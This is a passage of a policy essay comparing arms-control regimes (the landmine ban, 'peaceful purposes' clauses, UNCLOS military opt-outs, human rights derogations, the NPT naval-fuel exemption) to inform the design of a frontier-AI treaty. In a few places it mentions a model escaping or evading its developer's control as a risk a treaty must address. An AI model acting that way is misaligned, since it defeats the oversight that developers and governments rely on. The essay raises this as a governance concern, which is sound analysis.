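Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell below 4,000 in 2013 but reached 6,929 in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest annual total since 2020 and attributes it partly to new use and production. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, which together make up just over half of the world total. Neither country belongs to the treaty. The 2025 figure is well below the estimated 26,000 a year of the 1990s, but the size of the decline is uncertain because the recent figures count recorded cases.

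The treaty doesn't account for all of the improvement. Clinton declared a permanent ban on American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1994, and Russia suspended exports of certain types that December. In May 1996, before the Canadian initiative, Clinton ordered the military to give up mines that remain active indefinitely, except in Korea. The United States had destroyed 1.5 million of them by September 1997. Clinton also said that, before the treaty existed, mine deaths had halved in the parts of Cambodia where American experts worked. The end of wars in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique would have reduced casualties with or without the treaty.

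Governments also chose whether to join, and those that joined often had less need for mines. According to the Arms Control Association, nearly three quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem. A simple comparison between parties and non-parties would therefore exaggerate the treaty's effect.

The best evidence that the treaty changed governments' behaviour is that states that had wanted to keep their stockpiles destroyed them. Finland refused to sign in 1997, joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, within the treaty's four-year deadline. It had little evident reason to do so without the treaty. The treaty also set deadlines for clearance and created a public reporting system. In 2025 clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), though some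 of that work would have gone ahead with ordinary aid money.

The ban on cluster munitions has had a similar effect on its members' stocks but less effect on states outside it. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war. In 2026 ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign against mines and cluster munitions, reported that Thailand, which is not a party to the convention, had admitted using them, and that Mali, which is a party, faced calls for an investigation.

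### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

Five states left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the worsening threat. None was at war, so the treaty's rule delaying withdrawal until an armed conflict ends did not apply. Lebanon has since joined, bringing membership to 162 states by November 2026.

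The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. The Polish order would equal more than a quarter of all the mines parties have destroyed. Finland plans to begin producing a million mines in 2028, about as many as it gave up.

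Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because its withdrawal would have no effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. According to UN News (2025), its government argues that it may do so while fighting an international armed conflict. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, calls the suspension unlawful in its *Major Findings* (2025). The following year's edition accuses Ukraine of using and producing antipersonnel mines, including some that were 3D-printed and some dropped from drones.

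Ukraine has a possible argument for suspending the landmine treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the objection to it is stronger. Article 62 of the Convention lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Ukraine could say that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale when it ratified in 2005, and that Article 20 of the landmine treaty deals with withdrawal and not suspension. However, the parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and the rule against withdrawing in wartime shows that they had considered war. That rule would have almost no effect if a state could suspend the treaty during a conflict.

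The reaction has been mostly verbal. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged governments to condemn the withdrawals and reject any suspension of core duties. Article 8 lets the parties send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of a breach, but the treaty provides no penalties. Ukraine's allies also have little wish to punish it while Russia uses mines extensively on Ukrainian territory.

### American policy outside the treaty

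American policy moved towards the treaty for a time. Human Rights Watch (2000) describes a plan announced in May 1998 to stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, except in mixed anti-tank systems. Clinton also promised to sign the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives. Campaigners objected that this gave the Pentagon no reason to hurry, since it could keep its mines until it found a substitute. In 2004 the Bush administration dropped the goal of joining. Barack Obama restricted use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022.

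In November 2024 Biden nevertheless decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed Biden's limits on American use. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, the 2026 Landmine Monitor reports visual evidence that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but Gator normally scatters antipersonnel mines with them, which makes it the kind of mixed system the United States tried to protect at Oslo. The evidence is second-hand, and the Monitor says only "possibly".

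### Did refusing exemptions work?

Supporters of the refusal can point to the governments that joined without getting what they wanted. Venezuela signed even though the conference had rejected its proposed exception for emergencies. Australia, Japan and Spain also signed. Greece and Turkey, which Velin had expected to stay out, became parties in 2003.

The ban also seems to have influenced states that never joined. The United States is known to have used antipersonnel mines only once between the 1991 Gulf War and 2025, in Afghanistan in 2002. This was partly because of the kinds of war it fought, in which it had complete control of the air and little need to defend fixed positions. But its governments repeatedly described their policies by how closely they matched the treaty, which is hard to explain if the ban had no influence on them. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers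 Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* records that the ban's backers hoped in 1997 for this kind of moral influence.

Critics can reply that the treaty mainly bound governments that expected peace, because many of the main producers and users stayed out and some members left when mines became militarily useful to them again. Russia never joined, and in 2023 it became the first country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024). The treaty influenced the United States, but that influence had no legal force, so a new administration could end it with a memorandum.

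A more flexible treaty might have kept the five states as members. With an exception for serious threats, Poland could have laid mines on its border but would still have had to report annually to the other parties, clear the mines afterwards and help victims. As a non-party, it has none of these obligations under the treaty. But the same exception would have let Finland keep its million mines from the start, and perhaps let Greece, Turkey and Ukraine keep theirs. Refusing exceptions kept tens of millions of mines out of arsenals for many years, though five of the 166 members left in a crisis. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. For landmines, refusing exceptions was probably the better choice, although that judgment would change if more states under threat left.

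### What is different about frontier AI

Axworthy could conclude the landmine treaty without the United States because landmines were cheap and more than 50 countries made them. Each government that gave them up removed a source of harm, whatever the United States did. Very few states can train frontier AI models, and the United States and China have by far the largest industries. If a hundred other governments promised never to train one, the amount of dangerous training would hardly change. The United States and China therefore have much more bargaining power than the United States had at Oslo, and negotiators could not finish an AI treaty without them.

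The same concentration makes an exemption more damaging. The Korean exception concerned mines on one peninsula, mostly in marked fields. An exemption for the American and Chinese defence ministries could cover a large share of the world's capacity to train dangerous models. Mines also injure only people nearby, whereas a model that escaped its developer's control, or whose weights a spy copied, could cause harm in any country.

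Moral pressure would probably also develop more slowly for AI. The campaign against landmines could show governments thousands of people who had lost limbs, while the most serious risks from frontier AI have not yet produced comparable victims. Armies also had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes as landmines, but a ministry may see no substitute for a more capable model. Public opinion could shift after a major accident, but by then the exemptions might already be part of the treaty.

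The cluster munitions convention is a more useful guide for drafting. Its negotiators exempted weapons with features that an expert could count or weigh, and rejected reliability claims that had proved wrong in the field. An AI treaty that exempted military models whenever they passed their own ministry's safety tests would again rely on the kind of test results that were discredited when the M85 submunition was used in the field. Training compute is easier to measure than safety, but a compute limit does not separate military models from civilian ones.

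A clause like Article 21 would need more care in an AI treaty. A soldier who fights beside an army with cluster bombs does not acquire the bombs, but an ally that receives a model's weights has the weapon itself and can copy it. The clause could let a party take a frontier model from a state outside the treaty and avoid every duty on training and testing. To prevent this, negotiators could permit joint operations but apply the testing duties to any model that a party's own forces run.

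A delay might be easier to accept than a permanent exemption, because it ends without a new negotiation. Nine years would be far too long for AI, though, given that researchers published the design behind today's large language models in 2017, only nine years before 2026. A delay of a few months, limited to a ministry's existing models, would give the ministry time to arrange secure testing without exempting later models.

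## Peaceful purposes clauses in Antarctica, outer space and the seabed

Unlike the landmine treaty, which bans one kind of weapon everywhere, four older treaties limit military activity in particular places. All four use the phrase "peaceful purposes", and how much military activity they allow depends largely on whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive. Under the first reading, armed forces cannot do military work in those places. Under the second, they may do anything international law does not already forbid, so the clause hardly restricts them.

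### How the four treaties differ

The table compares the *Antarctic Treaty* (1959), the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) and the *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982).

| Place | What the treaty expressly bans | Military activity it leaves open | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Any measure of a military nature | Soldiers and equipment supporting science or other peaceful work | Observers from other parties, anywhere and at any time |
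| The Moon and other celestial bodies | Bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres | Soldiers supporting science or other peaceful work. States could dispute anything not on the list | Other parties, after notice and on a basis of reciprocity |
| Earth orbit | Weapons of mass destruction | Reconnaissance, navigation, communications and conventional weapons | Nobody has a right to inspect satellites |
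| The seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast | Weapons of mass destruction placed there, and facilities specifically designed for them | Everything else, including listening devices | Other parties, by observation that does not interfere |
| The high seas | The threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter | Patrols, exercises and missile submarines | No inspectors, though courts can hear some disputes |

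The Antarctic Treaty has the strictest clause of the three. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to use the continent "for peaceful purposes only". The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and the words "inter alia" show that the list is not complete. States may still use military personnel and equipment for peaceful purposes. For example, an air force may fly scientists to the South Pole, provided its government tells the other parties in advance about the personnel and equipment it is sending.

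The original parties, and later ones that do substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint observers with "complete freedom of access at any time". All stations are open to them, as are ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. A host has no right to refuse them on security grounds. The treaty preserves states' rights on the high seas around the continent, so a warship may still cross the Southern Ocean.

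The Outer Space Treaty repeats much of this wording, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study, points out that the clause requiring exclusively peaceful use does not mention "outer space" itself. A satellite that photographs another country's missile bases therefore breaks neither that clause nor the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

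The law of the sea convention reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes in a single sentence and does not define the phrase. It has a similar clause for the deep seabed. Navies still hold manoeuvres at sea to stay ready for combat, sometimes testing weapons, and run cyber operations through ships and submarine cables, as the book chapter *Military Activities* describes.

States gave up even less in the 1971 treaty on the seabed. It bans nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor but not those on submarines, which were already the main way of hiding missiles at sea. A state may even place the banned weapons within twelve miles of its own coast. The parties promised to continue negotiating to prevent an arms race on the seabed, but no further treaty followed. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

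### Non-military or non-aggressive

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union argued that American reconnaissance satellites were incompatible with the peaceful use of space. The United States replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive. The same disagreement came up in the law of the sea negotiations in the 1970s, when Ecuador and some other developing countries wanted to exclude all military activities from areas reserved for peaceful purposes. The United States answered that the phrase "peaceful purposes" "did not, of course, preclude military activities generally", as quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause*. In its view, specific limits required a detailed arms control agreement.

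The Antarctic Treaty offers the strongest support for reading "peaceful" as "non-military". It lists military measures as examples of what peaceful use excludes. It also expressly allows soldiers to help with science, which would be unnecessary if "peaceful" ruled out only aggression. The Outer Space Treaty has the same permission for the Moon, and a lawyer can argue that a phrase borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty should keep its original meaning.

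Supporters of the non-aggressive reading can cite the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to act in accordance with the UN Charter, which in turn permits self-defence. For the sea, they can cite Article 301 of the 1982 convention, "Peaceful uses of the seas", which requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force. Another article, on ships passing through coastal waters, lists threats of force separately from weapons exercises, so the drafters evidently did not regard every exercise as a threat. The convention also lets states keep disputes about military activities out of its courts. This suggests that not all such activities are unlawful, but doesn't prove it, because states can also have disputes about unlawful activities.

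State practice settled the argument about military uses of orbit. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in 1960. The Soviet Union had a working system by 1962 and dropped its objection to such satellites in 1963. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's technical means of monitoring, which included satellites. By then each relied on its own satellites to count the other's missiles, and neither had reason to revive the reading of "peaceful" as "non-military". Dozens of states now use satellites for military communications or navigation.

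States' acceptance of military satellites is weaker evidence of what "peaceful" means than it first appears. The Outer Space Treaty's duty of exclusively peaceful use covers only celestial bodies, so states could accept the satellites without deciding what soldiers may do on the Moon. If an officer at a civilian lunar station used its telescope to track a rival's satellites, the treaty's list of banned activities would not cover it. The tracking would be unlawful if "peaceful" means non-military and lawful if it means non-aggressive. Nobody has yet done anything on the Moon that would force governments to choose between the two readings.

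The dispute also continues in the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Brazil, India and Malaysia declared on joining the convention that foreign navies may not hold exercises there without the coastal state's consent. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom declared the opposite. *Peaceful Purposes Reservation in the Law of the Sea* (2023) examines whether current law can justify a broad reading of the clause in these zones, and describes military activities there as still controversial. Practice therefore resolved the question only where the main military powers wanted the same freedom and no coastal state stood to lose from it.

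### Keeping military disputes away from judges

Under the law of the sea convention, a state can generally take another to a court or tribunal without obtaining its consent for each case. Article 298 allows a party to opt out of this for "disputes concerning military activities" by making a written declaration when it joins or at any later time. The party must still fulfil every duty in the convention, but other states cannot force it into court or tribunal proceedings over its military activities.

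Damrosch (2016), in *Military Activities in the UNCLOS Compulsory Dispute Settlement System*, calls the option to exclude military disputes a central part of the bargain between governments that wanted compulsory settlement and those that did not. She counts fewer than 25 of the 168 parties as ever having used it, but they include China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. A state that makes a declaration excluding such disputes also cannot bring them against other states without their consent. In October 2012 Argentina withdrew its declaration before suing Ghana over an Argentine naval ship detained in a Ghanaian port at creditors' request.

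*The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), which the Philippines brought against China, was the first case in which a tribunal interpreted the opt-out. China had made its declaration in 2006 and refused to take part in the case. The tribunal reached opposite results on two of the Philippines' complaints.

One dispute concerned Mischief Reef, which is in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and is under water at high tide. China built structures there in 1995 and described them as shelters for fishermen. By November 2015 it had created more than five square kilometres of new land, with fortified seawalls and a long cleared strip that observers took for a future runway. A Chinese spokesperson had said the works would serve civilian demands "besides satisfying the need of necessary military defense". To obtain a ruling, the Philippines had to argue that the construction was civilian. The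 tribunal agreed because China had repeatedly said so, including when President Xi Jinping denied any intention to militarise the islands. It then found that China had violated the Philippines' exclusive right to authorise building on the reef.

The other complaint concerned Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine troops lived on a grounded naval ship. Chinese government vessels had tried at least twice to stop supplies and replacement troops from reaching it. As far as the tribunal knew, these were not naval vessels, though Chinese warships were reportedly nearby. The tribunal nevertheless called the standoff a "quintessentially military situation" and held that it had no jurisdiction. China had never invoked its opt-out declaration in the case, but the tribunal held that such a declaration applies automatically until the state withdraws it.

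Relying on a government's own description is risky because the description may be untrue or become untrue. China had reportedly placed missiles on Mischief Reef by 2018. But in this case the approach worked against China, because calling the works civilian exposed it to a judgment that it could have tried to avoid by calling them military.

Three years later another court gave less weight to a state's description. In November 2018 Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, and seized them with 24 servicemen on board. Russia and Ukraine had both opted out of compulsory settlement of disputes over military activities. When Ukraine asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of the ships and men, Russia replied that the dispute concerned military activities.

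In its order of May 2019, the tribunal looked at the nature of the events in their circumstances and held that neither the type of ship nor the parties' labels could decide the matter. Russia had stopped the ships from passing through the strait, pursued them when they turned back, and charged the crews with crossing its border illegally. The tribunal considered this closer to law enforcement than to a military operation and, by nineteen votes to one, ordered Russia to release the ships and crews. At that stage it needed only to find that an arbitral tribunal might plausibly have jurisdiction. Russia returned the crews in a prisoner exchange that September and the ships in November.

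In 2022 the arbitral tribunal that took over the case found that at least part of the confrontation on the day of the seizure was a military activity outside its jurisdiction, but that the detention and prosecution that followed were not. It left the exact dividing line to the next stage of the case. A single incident can therefore begin as a military activity and, within hours, become something a tribunal can rule on.

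These rulings bear on a long debate in the United States, which has never joined the convention. When the Senate's foreign relations committee recommended joining in 2004, it proposed an understanding that each party has "the exclusive right to determine" whether its activities are military, without review. This would make the opt-out self-judging, like the widest reading of the security exception in trade law. Jack Goldsmith and Jeremy Rabkin, who opposed the treaty, objected that such a condition was a forbidden reservation and that international tribunals would still decide whether it was valid.

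Damrosch thought the 2016 award should reassure sceptics in the Senate, because a case ought to end once the US government explicitly and publicly states that its forces' actions were military. The 2019 order weakens that assurance, because Russia called its conduct military in the proceedings and still lost. But Russia also prosecuted the sailors as ordinary border violators, so a government that described its conduct consistently from the beginning might do better.

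### Why the ban held in Antarctica

No government is publicly known to have built a fortified base or tested a weapon in Antarctica since the Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961, probably mainly because the parties gave up little. When they signed it in 1959, the continent was far from any likely target and had no permanent population to defend. The claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped, and the treaty froze all territorial claims without requiring anyone to renounce theirs. Each claimant could stop worrying that a rival would fortify the disputed land.

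Geography also made compliance easier to verify in Antarctica. Every station depends on ships or aircraft for fuel, food and people, and there are few good places to land, so a secret base would be hard to build and even harder to supply. An inspector who reaches a station can usually see whether it contains artillery. Dual-use equipment is more difficult to judge because, for example, a satellite dish that receives weather data for scientists can also receive data for a navy.

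Inspections let governments confirm that their neighbours in Antarctica are complying, but governments may have accepted such intrusive inspections because the continent had little military value. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over the seabed a decade later, they had missile submarines to protect. They accepted a much narrower ban and a right to observe only from outside, unless the parties agreed on something more.

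Armed forces already want general-purpose AI models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, so they would lose far more by giving up military use of frontier AI than they did by giving up military use of Antarctica. Some uses are still easy to renounce because no government wants them yet. The Biden-Xi statement about human control over nuclear weapons may be an example. Like the seabed treaty, it did not require either side to abandon an existing programme.

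AI work is only partly visible from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, which needs a great deal of power and cooling, but the images do not show whether the computers inside are training a model for hospitals or for an air force. A ministry can also run a finished model in a much smaller building. An unexplained data centre is weaker evidence of military use than an unexplained runway in Antarctica, because it could belong to any technology company.

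Inspection on Antarctic terms looks the least likely. Foreign observers with free access at any time could learn military secrets in a classified data centre, and might be able to copy the model weights. Antarctic stations also stand on land whose ownership the parties have agreed not to settle, whereas a defence ministry's computers are normally on its own country's territory, where the government is used to deciding who may enter a military site.

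### A clause reserving frontier AI for peaceful purposes

Suppose negotiators wrote that parties "shall use frontier AI exclusively for peaceful purposes". The table applies each reading to the two invented projects and two other cases.

| Activity | If "peaceful" means non-military | If "peaceful" means non-aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Project A: a defence ministry uses its own model for planning, weapons research and cyber operations | Banned | Allowed, except in an unlawful use of force |
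| Project B: a company sells a model to banks and hospitals, and an intelligence agency fine-tunes a copy | The commercial service is allowed. The agency's copy depends on whether its work counts as military | Allowed |
| Army doctors use a model to study an infectious disease | Allowed, like soldiers supporting science in Antarctica | Allowed |
| A company trains a dangerous civilian model and does not test it | Allowed | Allowed |

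If "peaceful" means non-military, the clause would limit military uses of AI, and the states with the largest military programmes would probably reject it. They could also sign it and read "peaceful" as non-aggressive, a reading the United States has defended for the high seas. The ministry in Project A could then continue as before, because the clause would add almost nothing to the UN Charter, which already forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

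It is also unclear whether "shall use" covers training a model. If not, the ministry could train a model for war and keep it ready, and would breach the clause only when it used the model. The Antarctic clause avoids this problem by naming preparations, such as bases and weapons tests, as well as operations. An AI clause would similarly have to name training, fine-tuning and internal use.

The company in the last row complies on either reading, since it has no military purpose. But a model that evades its developer's control is dangerous whatever the developer wanted it for, so a clause about purpose misses much of the risk from frontier AI. The ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit applies regardless of purpose, so a government can't justify placing a nuclear weapon there by promising to use it only in self-defence. A duty to test every model above a certain amount of training compute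 would also apply regardless of purpose, to both the ministry and the company. Nuclear safeguards instead distinguish explosives from permitted military uses such as submarine reactors.

Negotiators might also copy Article 298 and let parties exclude disputes about military AI from a tribunal's jurisdiction. At sea, a government may hesitate to call its activity military because doing so could harm it diplomatically, as China apparently did at Mischief Reef. The ministry in Project A would not hesitate, since everyone already knows that a defence ministry does military work. The government in Project B might, because foreign banks could stop buying a model it had declared military. A tribunal could follow the 2019 order and examine the activity for itself, but the tribunal in the Kerch case had public criminal charges and a documented chase to examine. For a classified model, the government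 that wanted to avoid the case would hold most of the evidence.

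## Notified and reviewed departures from a treaty

A government that relies on a scope exclusion or a peaceful purposes clause need not tell anyone when it starts military work. But a government that derogates from a human rights treaty must notify the other parties, and a court or committee can examine what it did. The inspection system for nuclear material has a comparable procedure for submarine fuel. Such a procedure in an AI treaty could let a state keep the content of a project secret while other governments knew that it existed and roughly how large it was.

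### How a state suspends human rights duties

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights set out much the same procedure. The European article was based on a draft of the UN one.

The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", which the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) defines as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The danger must be actual or imminent, and the restrictions the convention allows in normal times must be plainly inadequate. A crisis in one region can qualify. The UN covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), even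 an armed conflict counts only if it threatens the life of the nation, and ordinary restrictions are generally enough for a natural disaster or a violent demonstration.

Each measure must also be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The Committee applies this test to a measure's duration, geographical area and subject matter. A government that has validly suspended the right to liberty must therefore still justify the particular detention powers it uses. The European Court asks whether ordinary laws would have been enough and whether the measure had safeguards against abuse.

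Some duties continue in every emergency. Both treaties always forbid torture, slavery and punishment under retroactive criminal laws. Both also protect the right to life, though the European convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The covenant adds other rights, including freedom of thought and religion. The Committee considers that several duties not on the covenant's list must continue too, including the duty to provide an effective remedy, because a government could otherwise undermine a protected right by suspending the procedures that protect it.

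Under the European convention, a government usually gives notice by sending the Secretary General of the Council of Europe a letter with its reasons and copies of the emergency laws. The Secretary General forwards these to the other parties. The notice may come shortly after the measure. The Court has accepted a delay of twelve days, while the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints first, rejected delays of three and four months. A state that gives no official and public notice cannot rely on Article 15. The UN covenant requires immediate notice, and further notices when a state extends or ends the suspension.

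Neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits how long a derogation may last. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond, but it makes the final ruling, and its judgments are binding. The UN Human Rights Committee can only state its views.

### Two reviews of secret threats

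The European Court of Human Rights first reviewed a derogation in *Lawless v. Ireland*. On 8 July 1957 Ireland brought a 1940 detention law into force. That month it detained Gerard Lawless, whom it suspected of working with the IRA, a banned armed group, and held him for five months without trial. It wrote to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe on 20 July to report the measure. The Court found that the detention was contrary to the right to liberty, so Ireland could defend it only through the derogation.

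The Court accepted that there was an emergency. A secret army was operating from Irish territory, its attacks had been increasing since autumn 1956, and a fatal ambush near the border in early July had made the danger imminent. The Court also thought detention strictly necessary, because the group's secrecy and the fear it created made evidence for a trial very hard to gather. Sealing the border would have harmed the whole population. The detention law also had safeguards. Parliament could cancel the powers at any time, and a commission of two judges and an army officer could require the government to release a detainee. Lawless went free in December 1957 after promising to take no part in illegal activities. Ireland won the case in July 1961.

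The United Kingdom lost a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2009 (*Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they risked torture abroad. No other party to the convention derogated over the threat from al-Qaeda. A special tribunal that examined the secret evidence agreed that there was an emergency, and so did eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

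But the House of Lords held in December 2004 that the measures were not strictly required, because British suspects also posed a threat and the law left them free. The ruling did not oblige the government to release anyone, but the government had the law repealed, and the remaining detainees left prison in March 2005, some after more than three years. The European Court agreed with the House of Lords on both points and found a violation for nine of the eleven applicants.

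A reviewer can therefore accept a government's account of a secret threat and still reject its response. The judges needed no classified evidence to see that the law treated British and foreign suspects differently. A reviewer under an AI treaty might accept that a defence ministry needed a secret model but reject its decision to skip safety testing.

### How fully states notify and how long emergencies last

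Governments have a mixed record on notification. In 2001 the UN Committee complained that many notices were only summaries and that some governments had sent none. It had sometimes learned of a state of emergency only while examining a country's periodic report. The Committee gave no figures, and a count of notices would leave out unreported emergencies.

European reviewers have seldom rejected a government's claim that it faced an emergency. The Commission rejected the Greek military government's claim in 1969, and Greece then left the Council of Europe. In 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's claim that post-election demonstrations in its capital, Yerevan, amounted to an emergency. Critics accuse the Court of tolerating poor notices and very long emergencies.

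The UN Committee insists that derogations must be temporary, but the European Court has never explicitly required this. Britain's last derogation over Northern Ireland ran from 1988 to 2001. France's derogation after the Paris attacks of 2015 and Turkey's after the attempted coup of 2016 each lasted about two years.

The evidence on military operations is more discouraging for an AI treaty. The European Court of Human Rights notes that by August 2023 no state had ever derogated for an operation outside its own territory, although several had fought abroad. The Court thinks this may be because states believe the convention does not apply to such operations. If an AI treaty offered governments both a notification procedure and an arguable exclusion for defence, most would probably rely on the exclusion.

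### Taking nuclear material out of safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. These checks are called safeguards. The treaty does not forbid military uses that involve no explosive, such as submarine reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets a rule for the fuel (VCDNP, 2021).

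1. The state informs the IAEA that it wants to use the material for a permitted military purpose, and makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or break a promise to use it only peacefully.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. While the material is exempt, the state keeps the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports.
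4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA's consent covers matters such as timing and reporting. It does not cover approval of the military activity, and the IAEA may not demand classified information about it. According to Carlson (2021), the drafters wanted to protect classified information but worried that paragraph 14 could become a loophole for making weapons, so they intended the exemption to be as narrow as possible. He finds nothing in the rules that stops a state from agreeing to further checks.

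Paragraph 14 suits routine defence work better than a human rights derogation does, because it requires no emergency. The check on the state is that the arrangement must be in place before inspections of the material stop.

The main worry about paragraph 14 is that a state could divert the fuel to weapons while inspectors have no access to it. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* proposes that states without nuclear weapons not use highly enriched uranium in future warships, because it is the fuel closest to weapons material. It also calls for clearer rules on when safeguards stop and restart. A state that could claim the exemption while still making the fuel would keep much more of the process from inspectors.

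### The submarine negotiations in 2026

No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement when VCDNP (2023) reviewed the procedure. Australia may be the first. It plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a June statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, reports that consultations with the IAEA are continuing, including on how to divide the new facilities into areas for which inspectors can account for the nuclear material. Meanwhile, the IAEA has visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples.

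Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine and is negotiating "special procedures" under a four-party safeguards agreement. The talks involve the IAEA and ABACC, an inspectorate jointly run by Brazil and Argentina. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, described this cooperation as ongoing in 2025, and neither side appears to have announced a final agreement since. South Korea also wants nuclear-powered attack submarines. Rauf (2026) argues that the country's agreements already oblige it to report these plans to the IAEA, years before any fuel could leave safeguards.

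China opposes the AUKUS plan and has repeatedly put it on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency's work. The amount and type of fuel are a large part of the controversy. According to an objection that the IAEA circulated to its members in 2024, the submarines would use an estimated 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices at 25 kilograms each, the amount the IAEA uses in its planning. A 2023 document, also circulated by the IAEA, put the amount at about two tonnes or more and warned of a difficult precedent, because nobody had experience of suspending safeguards in this way.

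The three partners answered China in *Agenda item 7* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). They argued that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium enriched to any level, provided the states meet their safeguards obligations. They also rejected claims that the IAEA's staff were under pressure to agree and that the Board would have no role. The Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". Meanwhile, they said, the IAEA has authority to negotiate with each member in confidence.

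The partners have the better legal argument on whether paragraph 14 covers submarine fuel. China's concern about the precedent is harder to answer, because a less cooperative state could later demand the same terms. The phrase "appropriate action" also does not settle whether the Board must approve the arrangement or may only take note of it. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating who must approve an arrangement and by what vote.

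### Leaving because of extraordinary events

Like the seabed treaty, the NPT lets a state that cites "extraordinary events" withdraw altogether on three months' notice. The state must describe the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The table compares this right with the other two procedures.

| | Human rights derogation | Paragraph 14 | NPT withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | A party in an emergency | A state with a standard safeguards agreement | Any party |
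| For what | Measures the emergency strictly requires | Military uses other than explosives | Extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests |
| On whose judgment | The state's, with review by a court or committee | The state's on the use, and both sides' on timing and reporting | The state's own |
| Notice | Immediately, or soon after the measure | Before safeguards stop | Three months in advance |
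| Duties that remain | All others, including those that no state can suspend | The ban on nuclear weapons, reports on the exempt material, and safeguards on everything else | All of them until the notice expires, then none under the treaty |

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that one more day was enough. Other governments disputed this, and the parties have never formally settled North Korea's status. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites the case as evidence that withdrawal clauses can cause tension over whether a withdrawal is legitimate. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

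Three months' notice gives other governments some time to negotiate or prepare, but it does not stop a state that has decided to leave. When a state withdraws, other governments also lose information, because standard safeguards agreements last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. But a state that uses paragraph 14 for its submarines still has to admit inspectors to its power stations.

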